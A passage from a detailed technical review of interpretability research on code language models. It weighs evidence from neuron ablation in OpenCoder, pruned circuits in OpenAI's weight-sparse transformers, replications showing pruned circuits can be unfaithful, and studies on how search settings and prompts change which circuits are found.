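The effect is far larger than the median for two constructs, `try` and `lambda`. At the `try` positions, the model normally gives the correct token a probability of about 92% (a loss of 0.088 nats). Removing the carriers raises the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set does, which is enough to lower that probability to about 0.2%. For `lambda`, which defines a small unnamed function, the normal loss is 1.40 nats and the excess is 4.99 nats, equivalent to a fall from about 25% to 0.2%.

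Wilam concludes in the companion study that the model depends more on its current carriers as training continues. The increase after the first checkpoint is fairly clear. The later increase, between 84 billion and 2 trillion tokens, is less certain because the intervals overlap almost completely and the number of constructs above the random average doesn't change.

The null is much better documented than in July. With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, which is still just below 0.05 when multiplied by the number of constructs, 16. Eight constructs pass that test individually at the end of training. Wilam ranks the carriers against the random sets because the spread of the random results keeps growing as more sets are added, since a few sets happen to include neurons essential to the model.

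*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found that removing a few "keystone" neurons made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse, while removing random neurons from the same kinds of module did limited damage. If OpenCoder has such a neuron, a random 5% of its neurons would include it in about 16 of the 320 sets, so beating all 320 is a demanding standard.

But the carriers may include keystone neurons too, since many of them are shared by many constructs. Removing the carriers of `try` might disable the model's ability to predict Python in general. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measures each construct only at its own positions and has no counterpart to the checker prompts. It therefore meets only one of the July study's two conditions.

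The measured effect also depends on how Wilam defines a neuron's usual behaviour. When the study uses a single average for all positions instead of 20 separate ones, the median effect at the end of training rises from 0.40 to 0.73 nats. Wilam attributes this to the single average letting in neurons whose activations are large only because of where they are read, and to ablation having a larger effect on such neurons. If so, a random set of 7,373 ordinary neurons is too easy a comparison for carriers, which are selected for responding unusually strongly. Random sets matched for activity at the construct would be fairer.

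Wilam took the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion training tokens and removed them from the finished model. They had qualified by the same rule for the same construct, but only 14% were still carriers. Removing them raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, which isn't clearly different from zero (p = 0.09), and by 0.28 nats less than removing the current carriers. For removal to do clear harm, the neurons therefore have to respond strongly to the construct in the finished model, not just earlier in training.

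### Unusual states

Both experiments set activations to zero, a value that a neuron may rarely take. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that zeroing activations can cause disruptions that don't occur naturally in the model.

How much the replacement value matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed units involved in English grammar by setting their activations either to zero or to an average. In Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and two other models, the drops in performance under the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 or more), because average activations in these models are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero. Li and Subramani repeated their ablations with averages and reached the same conclusions.

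Setting the carriers among the keyword neurons to their average activations instead of zero would be an easy check, because the calibrated study already includes each OpenCoder neuron's average activation on ordinary code for 20 kinds of position. This would remove what is unusual about the carriers' response to the construct and leave their ordinary activity in place.

### Compensation

Ablation can also make neurons look less important than they are. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps towards their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured 81 downstream units. The contributions of 68 units changed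 roughly in proportion to the step, and 52 of these counteracted the main neurons.

On their account, the opposing units, which they call counterweights, were already offsetting the signal before the removal, and the offset disappears along with the signal. Nothing switches on to repair the damage. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 nats of support for the colon after `try`, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.8. Removing the neuron also removes that subtraction, so the loss rises by only 1.2 nats.

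*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar release in Pythia-410M. As the researchers successively removed ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text, other heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) keeps the more traditional view that some components are dormant backups. It finds them by removing the main components, then looking for others whose removal now does more harm. Under either account, a single ablation can greatly understate what the neurons contribute.

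This is a particular problem for the Qwen experiment, which removed dimensions in only one layer at a time. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type together caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. A small effect from removing the `for` dimensions in layer 21 therefore doesn't show that Qwen makes little use of its `for` dimensions across the whole model. The OpenCoder experiment removed carriers from every layer together, which may be one reason its effects are larger, though the model, units and measure also differ.

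### From neurons that matter to a circuit

The two experiments support the claim that some of the selected neurons matter to predictions on some constructs. To call them a circuit for `try`, a researcher would also have to show that their role is specific to `try`, that they can produce the behaviour, and that they work together. Specificity was also an issue for the language-specific neurons, since removing Llama's Python neurons also badly hurt its performance on JavaScript.

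Testing whether neurons are specific to a construct requires comparing the effects of their removal across constructs, as in a strict double dissociation. Li and Subramani made this kind of comparison between tasks. Removing a task's own hidden neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did, depending on the search method. The exception was a task about working out who receives an object in a sentence, where removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. Applied to OpenCoder's 16 constructs, the same design would give 256 effects, one for each pairing of removed neurons and tested construct. If removing the `try` carriers damages `while`, `with` and `lambda` as much as it damages `try`, they are neurons for code in general. Removing the carriers unique to `try` separately from those it shares with other constructs would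 show which of them cause the damage.

To test whether the neurons can produce the behaviour, a researcher could copy their activations from one prompt to another. A Python loop and a list comprehension would make a good pair. After `for x in items`, a loop needs a colon, but a comprehension such as `[x for x in items` can end with a closing bracket. Only a quarter of the loop's carriers are also carriers for the comprehension. If the loop's carriers represent the loop, copying their values into the comprehension should move probability from the bracket to the colon, while equally large changes to random neurons should not. Changing the values in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did, would show whether the prediction shifts with the size of the change or breaks down suddenly.

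*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) discusses arguments that copying can overstate a component's role, by changing the output through a route that the undisturbed model doesn't use, whereas ablation can understate that role. Agreement between the two methods would therefore be much better evidence than either alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions of causal claims in interpretability, adds that researchers often assume their chosen components cover every route to the output.

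Harm from removing the neurons would not show that they work together, because thousands of neurons could each shift the output slightly without affecting one another. If they form a circuit, removing the `try` neurons in early layers should change the activity of those in later layers. Blocking only that influence, while leaving the early neurons' other effects intact, should reproduce part of the drop in prediction.

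## Are the small circuits found by pruning the ones the model uses?

A researcher can also start from a behaviour instead of a list of neurons, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, and delete parts of the model until only those needed for that behaviour remain. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models whose weights are mostly zero. Wilam extracted the keyword clusters in *CSP-Atlas* from one of these models. Interventions support the pruned circuits much better than they support the clusters, but a replication in February 2026 found that pruning can also produce circuits the full model doesn't use.

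### Training with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, every hidden neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues prevented this by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

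The models learned from Python code generated by older OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive programs. A table that adjusts the prediction according to the latest token alone stays dense, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. Some of what the model has learned about the token after `break` is therefore probably in this table rather than in any neuron.

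Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), still lists this as a drawback, along with the difficulty of keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For example, it should predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. They looked for the smallest set of *nodes* that can do each task. A node is a hidden neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single entry of the residual stream where a block reads from or writes to it. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron, the one entry it reads from, and the one entry it writes to form a circuit of three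 nodes and two edges.

Each node $i$ has an adjustable number $\tau_i$ that decides whether it stays:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $m_i$ is 1, the node keeps its activation $x_i$. If it is 0, the node is frozen at $\bar{x}_i$, its average over the training data. This mask lists nodes to keep, unlike the masks in Wilam's studies, which list active output dimensions. The search adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

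$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node kept. Because $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. Finally, the researchers choose the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores to get better-calibrated probabilities, a step they aren't sure is principled.

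They test whether each circuit is *sufficient*, meaning the model can still do the task with every other node frozen, and *necessary*, meaning that freezing only the circuit's nodes ruins performance. The circuits pass both tests, though the search is designed to find sufficient circuits. As with Wilam's ablations in OpenCoder, the drop in performance doesn't by itself show that a circuit is specific to its task.

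### Closing a string

In the clearest example, the model must end a string with `")` or `')`, depending on whether it began with `("` or `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later examined the weights of the circuit's two hidden neurons, and their descriptions help fill in the middle of the table.

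| Nodes | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Residual entries that the first MLP block reads | 2 | One marks a double quote, the other a single quote |
| Hidden neurons in that block | 2 | One is active on double quotes, the other on single quotes |
| Residual entries that the block writes to | 2 | Entry 985 is positive for either quote; entry 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
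| The same two entries, where an attention head in layer 10 reads them | 2 | They carry the position and type of the quote to the head |
| Query, key and value channels of that head | 3 | The query and key find the quote, and the value copies its type |
| Residual entry that the head writes to | 1 | Positive favours `")`, negative favours `')` |

The head has to ignore everything between the two quotes. It scores each earlier token by multiplying that token's key by a roughly constant query at the last token, and the key is large only where entry 985 detected a quote. Suppose the score is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at each of nine other tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights and gives the quote a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 94%. The value the head copies to the last token is then almost entirely the type of that quote.

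OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account of the work, describes the same algorithm and emphasises that deleting these few edges makes the model fail. The model's behaviour on ordinary Python code, outside the task, provides further evidence. There, the node in the last row of the table is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose that node as an especially clean example, and not all nodes are so consistent. The circuit's main components have 41 edges, so most of their connections do something other than this task.

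### Brackets and variable types

The second circuit predicts whether a list closes with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A later head favours `]]` when that average exceeds a threshold. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four edges.

The head averages over tokens, so the same number of open brackets gives a weaker signal in a longer input. Gao and colleagues used this to predict mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the head correctly detects a nested list. The same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so it should miss the nesting. As predicted, the full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite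 mistake, a double bracket at the end of a flat list. This is better evidence than the sufficiency check, because the errors were predicted from the circuit and occurred on inputs that the pruning had not used.

For the drawing of this circuit, the researchers removed by hand some components they considered redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 hidden neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

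The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the program assigns its value, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from there. The researchers are less certain of this account and call such circuits only partially interpretable.

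On average across all the tasks, pruned circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. The researchers worked out only these three circuits by hand. They chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

They also acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires, among other things, that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on other inputs, not just its average, without affecting the task. They argue that freezing nodes at their averages is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because putting a model in an unnatural state should usually harm its performance.

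### A replication finds unfaithful circuits

Drori (2026), in the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found cases where extracted circuits may lack *faithfulness*, meaning that they may not closely match the computation the full model performs. Drori trained three sparse models and one dense one, each with two layers, on short English stories instead of code. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, mostly held up. On a task about question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the margin was narrower.

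Drori then tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the ordinary version, the model should continue prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the altered version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on stories would not teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for one the model uses.

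The number of possible circuits helps explain this. A model with 10,000 nodes has about $10^{87}$ different sets of 30, and a gradient-guided search can find a useful set even if the model never uses it in that way. Drori cites earlier work in which masks made networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. The necessity check would reject the nonsense circuit, because the full model fails at the task with or without those nodes. The check helps less when the model can do the task but pruning finds a different way of doing it.

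On the sensible tasks, the pruned circuit worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned version, the head has no query or key nodes left, so it attends to every token equally. It still works because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names. The pruned circuit therefore omits the attention step the full model uses to find the name.

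Some nodes also changed roles. One was active on male names in the full model, but after pruning it had negative activations on female names. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. A researcher who looked only at the pruned model would mislabel both nodes.

The most direct test of faithfulness used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The pruning prompts always named one man and one woman, so two rules give the right answer:

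- use the pronoun that matches the first name;
- use the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it must rely mainly on the first rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs because they used the second rule. Circuits pruned from the same model with the same settings therefore made opposite predictions on new sentences.

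### How layer normalisation can help a circuit cheat

Part of the explanation is *layer normalisation*, a step that divides the residual vector by its size before the model computes its output. Removing nodes makes the vector smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.2 in favour of the right word, and the vector's size is 4. After normalisation, the support for that word is 2/4 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only two of the ten nodes and the size falls to 0.2, the support becomes 0.4/0.2 = 2, four times its value in the full model.

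This could also be how a head with uniform attention still works, since the name is only one of many tokens it averages, so the signal is much weaker than in the full model.

Drori tested the idea by recording the normalisation factors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but they weren't always more faithful. More of them handled same-gender pairs correctly in the larger of two models, but fewer did in the smaller one. Drori used one set of search settings per model for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain that difference.

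*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar effect of normalisation on conclusions about circuit size. It compares an image classifier with versions whose weights were pruned after training. With normalisation held fixed, circuits in four of the pruned models contained a larger share of the network's nodes than circuits in the dense original, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Those models were not trained with sparse weights from the start, so the result doesn't contradict the 16-fold difference, but it is a reason to measure that difference again with normalisation fixed.

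### What follows for the Python circuits

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages in the original work. Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. A commenter who had run similar experiments, apparently a member of the original team, was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, had already found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

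The string and bracket circuits have two kinds of support that Drori's unfaithful circuits lack: a node that keeps its meaning across ordinary code, and correct predictions about the full model's mistakes. The support for the other tasks in the set of 20 is mostly the two standard checks, which are much weaker evidence because pruning can easily satisfy the first.

### Ablating the rest in every combination

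Another reply, from a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, was that pruning tests only one state of the removed nodes, with all of them gone at once. The researcher argued that it can therefore select nodes whose effects happen to cancel in the right way.

Take four nodes that add 1, 2, −3 and −4 to the score for "is" after a male name. The full model's total is −4, so it doesn't predict "is". Pruning can keep the first two and get a total of 3. The remedy is to let an adversary put back any of the removed nodes. Restoring the last two returns the total to −4, and the circuit fails. If $K$ is the set of nodes to keep, $R$ is the rest, and $\mathcal{L}(A)$ is the loss when the nodes in $A$ are ablated, the search becomes

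$$\min_K \Big[\max_{A \subseteq R} \mathcal{L}(A) + \lambda\,|K|\Big].$$

Ordinary pruning tests only $A = R$. A version that needs less compute chooses $A$ at random. The commenter expects that an adversary would also remove the need to fix the normalisation, but suggests requiring the adversary to use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual prompts to break even a faithful circuit.

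*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of adversary to split the weight matrices of a small dense model into about 10,000 active parts. Only about 205 are needed at any one token, and training encourages the output to stay the same whichever of the others the adversary removes. The result is only moderately robust. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to find the worst combination, but 3.84 with 80 steps and 25.3 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, so researchers still have to decide how strong the adversary should be.

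Drori proposes agreeing on a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Even the first step is difficult. Drori tried counting how many of the model's 20 most important nodes appeared in each circuit, and every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep the model in its normal range, much like a constant, so a low score might not mean a circuit is wrong.

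### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid choosing a task at all. They set one weight to zero, leave everything else in place, and record where in a large sample of text the predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe those places, such as "the token is a digit". To test a function, they restore the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ the increase from removing the weight everywhere, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss when the weight is present only where $f$ is true, then

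$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}.$$

A description is good if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it is true of no more than half the tokens. A random description true of half the tokens would recover about 50%, so it would fail.

One weight in the sparse Python model is directly relevant to keywords, because the best description of where it matters was that the token is `import` or `from`. Restoring the weight at those tokens recovered 100% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none. But that description depends only on the word, not its grammatical role. Most uses of `import` in Python files are probably real import statements, so the test doesn't show whether the weight would matter equally in a comment.

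Another weight, in the string circuit, depends on more than the current token. Descriptions that could use only that token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Descriptions that could also use the previous eight tokens reached 0.83. For `import`, comparing descriptions with and without access to the syntax tree would separate the effect of the word from that of the construct. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest adding information from a parser in future work.

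The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a successful description. The last column counts only those that passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

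An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The rates vary by as much as 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the order of the four models stays the same.

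This is good evidence for sparse training, and it does not depend on pruning. Removing only one weight leaves little room for layer normalisation to enlarge a remnant or for nodes to take on new roles. However, the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the sparse Python model, about 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description.

### Keyword clusters in the same model

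According to the description of OpenAI's code release, *circuit sparsity*, the string circuit comes from a model with 118 million parameters and the other two come from one with 475 million. Wilam used the larger model, as OpenAI's page for the weights confirms. The string circuit, the best understood of the three, is therefore not evidence about the model the keyword clusters came from. The `import` weight probably isn't either, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found the string circuit's two neurons in the Python model they studied.

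Drori's criticisms don't apply to the clusters, since Wilam recorded the full model and pruned nothing. But the evidence for the circuits doesn't support the clusters either. Tests of sufficiency, necessity and prediction support only the particular sets of nodes tested, and Wilam's sets haven't been tested in these ways in the sparse model.

Wilam's method could miss the main steps of the bracket circuit, because they are in attention heads and Wilam recorded only MLP outputs. The strength of the nesting signal distinguishes a flat list from a nested one, so a threshold that records only "active" or "inactive" could also treat the two alike.

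Nobody seems to have compared the clusters with the pruned circuits, and Wilam doesn't cite the paper by Gao and colleagues. A comparison should be fairly easy, because OpenAI released pruned circuits along with its models, and several of the 20 tasks involve keywords: `for` against `while`, `with`, `lambda`, `else` against `elif`, and the indentation after a `for` loop. Wilam's output dimensions are the residual entries that an MLP block writes to, so one could count how many of a construct's concept-only dimensions appear in the matching circuit. At the strict threshold in layer 5, keyword constructs average fewer than two such dimensions each, out of 2,048, so even one match would be unlikely by chance, unless that dimension was active on all Python code.

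A lack of matches would be harder to interpret. The task that contrasts `for` with `while` favours nodes that differ between the two, so pruning could discard a dimension that responds equally to both, even if the model uses it for loops in general. None of the tasks covers the six atomic statements, so testing that group would need new tasks, such as one that contrasts `from math`, which has to continue with `import`, with `import math`, which can end the line.

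The OpenAI work's closest example of a keyword cluster comes from a different experiment. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps, called *bridges*, that translate activations between them. One entry in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True`, moved this entry to the value it has after `while True`, and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, though less sharply than in a similar test with quotation marks. This is a single example with a hand-picked entry, but the intervention links a group of keywords to a shared grammatical requirement.

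## Does the answer change with the search budget, the prompts or the training checkpoint?

Pruning one model repeatedly with the same settings can produce circuits that give different outputs on new inputs, and changing the settings can alter a study's main conclusion. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, searched for the components that make a code model write Python instead of Rust, C# or PHP. They used ten models: CodeLlama-7B, two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder and two of Qwen2.5-Coder, each in base and instruction-tuned versions.

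This study's components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and a single block contains thousands of hidden neurons. Its results are therefore relevant to how researchers decide that a behaviour is localised, but only indirectly to neurons for `import` or `for`.

### The component budget

Each prompt contains a short function in one language, followed by a comment that names the language again, so the next token should open a new function. The score for a prompt $x$ is the probability of tokens typical of the other language minus the probability of tokens typical of Python:

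$$\text{score}(x) = P_{\text{other}}(x) - P_{\text{Python}}(x).$$

For Rust, the first term is the total probability of tokens such as `fn` and `mut`, and the second is the total probability of tokens such as `def` and `self`. CodeLlama averages 0.82 on the Rust prompts and −0.69 on the matching Python prompts, a separation of 1.51 out of a possible 2.

The search has four steps:

1. Replace each component's activation with its average on the Rust prompts, and rank the components by how far the score falls.
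2. Keep the top 12 or the top 40. This number is the component budget.
3. Copy the activations of these candidates from the Rust prompt into the Python prompt. Add components in order of their individual effect until the combined shift reaches 90% of the shift from all the candidates.
4. Compare the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size, and correct for the number of settings tested.

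With a budget of 12, the circuit beat the random sets in one of 15 combinations of base model and language. With a budget of 40, it did so in six:

| Model | Language | Components in the circuit (budget 40) | Shift, budget 12 | Shift, budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Rust | 1 | +0.066 | +0.066 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | C# | 39 | −0.019 | +0.612 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | C# | 2 | +0.005 | +0.023 |
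| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | PHP | 2 | −0.006 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | PHP | 4 | −0.011 | +1.250 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | C# | 1 | −0.030 | +0.018 |

Five of the six circuits have four components or fewer, so they would have fitted into the smaller budget, but the search still missed them. Either their components ranked below twelfth in the first step, or the stopping rule, which depends on the combined effect of all the candidates, kept the search from isolating them.

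A circuit can also beat random sets while having little effect. Four of the six circuits move the score by less than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. One of the two with large effects needs 39 of the 40 candidates, so it is hardly compact. Only the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is both small and strong, and copying its activations turns the Python prompt's score positive.

Some circuits differed significantly from the random sets, but in the wrong direction. Copying C# activations into a Python prompt made CodeLlama more confident about Python, by as much as 0.43. Kumar and colleagues found that activations from the middle and late layers did similar damage for all three languages, so this result probably doesn't show a circuit that suppresses C#. The damage probably occurred because the model had computed those activations partway through a function, and they didn't fit a prompt that had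 just reached a language tag. For Rust and PHP, the search with the larger budget had selected one early MLP block and excluded the damaging components. For C#, it found no compact set and returned all 40 candidates. All five significant results in the wrong direction came from searches that had failed to find a compact set.

### The prompts

Kumar and colleagues then ran the same measurement on 128 pairs of naturally occurring programs in C# and PHP. The separation fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01, and no circuit beat the random sets. These programs end at arbitrary points, where the model is rarely about to write a keyword that identifies the language, so both terms of the score are close to zero. The first set of prompts measured how strongly a model follows a language tag where it has to choose.

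Ten plain requests with no language tag, such as one for a function that adds two numbers, come closer to measuring the model's ordinary preference for Python than either figure does. On these requests, the models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases. The lean was below 0.1 in the six cases from CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and about 0.2 to 0.4 in the six from Qwen2.5-Coder.

Changing the prompts can change which components a search finds, even when the task stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models sequences of random words in which the same five words occur twice. After the second occurrence, the model has to copy the word that followed the first. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixture, and ran three searches for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits. Each search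 tests the connections between components one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences do not necessarily mean that there are two mechanisms. Connections found for one frequency band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Repeating the search within one band also gave different connections that performed the same function.

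A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check this, the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the same analysis detected the difference. For the word task, the analysis could have missed advantages of about one to three percentage points.

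Makou and colleagues also show that a common shortcut can make circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

These results affect how to interpret overlaps between neuron sets. Wilam found that Python's `for` loop and its comprehensions share only about a quarter of their carriers, far less than the overlap between two batches of loop prompts. The difference is real, but it doesn't establish that the model computes the two constructs differently. That would take a transfer test, such as checking whether removing the loop's carriers also impairs the model's handling of comprehensions.

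### Smaller groups within a group

In Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing 18 particular neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba. The usual comparison, removing 18 random neurons, has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether every neuron in such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could do the same job.

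Yavuz used smaller models and groups of only 12 hidden neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions have two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" with Scar, the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a prompt that asked only for the main character into the model's run on the two-step question, and checked whether the model now preferred Simba.

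| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons did | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that was enough for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Changed answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each produce | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

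Whether a group looks unique depends partly on how confident the model was. Suppose each of the group's 12 neurons moves the score by 1. If the right answer leads by 3.5, any four neurons can overturn it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If it leads by 7.5, overturning it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Consistent with this, non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

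The neuron groups transferred well to other wordings of the same question. On different questions they moved the score by only about 9% to 18% of the original lead, compared with 150% or more on their own questions. But copying activations from an unrelated question into the neurons also did substantial damage, so part of the effect was general disruption.

A second experiment suggests that ablation can make neurons look more informative than they are. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the lead of the correct answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect of zeroing the selected neurons carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons,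 and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

The OpenCoder ablation could have the same problem, since it set carriers to zero and compared the effect with that of ablating random neurons. Setting the carriers of `try` to the values they take on `while` or `with` would show how much of the damage is specific to `try`.

### Circuits that barely overlap

After finding one circuit, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Their main task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In GPT-2, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that were each 100% accurate with all other connections set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. Two random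 sets of these sizes would share about 46.

The pattern held on eight other benchmarks. One of these, based on Python docstrings, produced two circuits with a similarity of 11% and accuracies of 99% and 100%. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating a discovered circuit as *the* mechanism for a task, though they still regard each circuit as causally relevant.

Their data also contain evidence of a common core. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues emphasise how few that is, but each circuit contained only about 3% of connections, so 20 circuits chosen independently at random would almost never all share even one. A circuit of those 11 alone was over 90% accurate, and one of just three of them reached 86.7%. When the search could not use those three, it found no good circuit for the full task.

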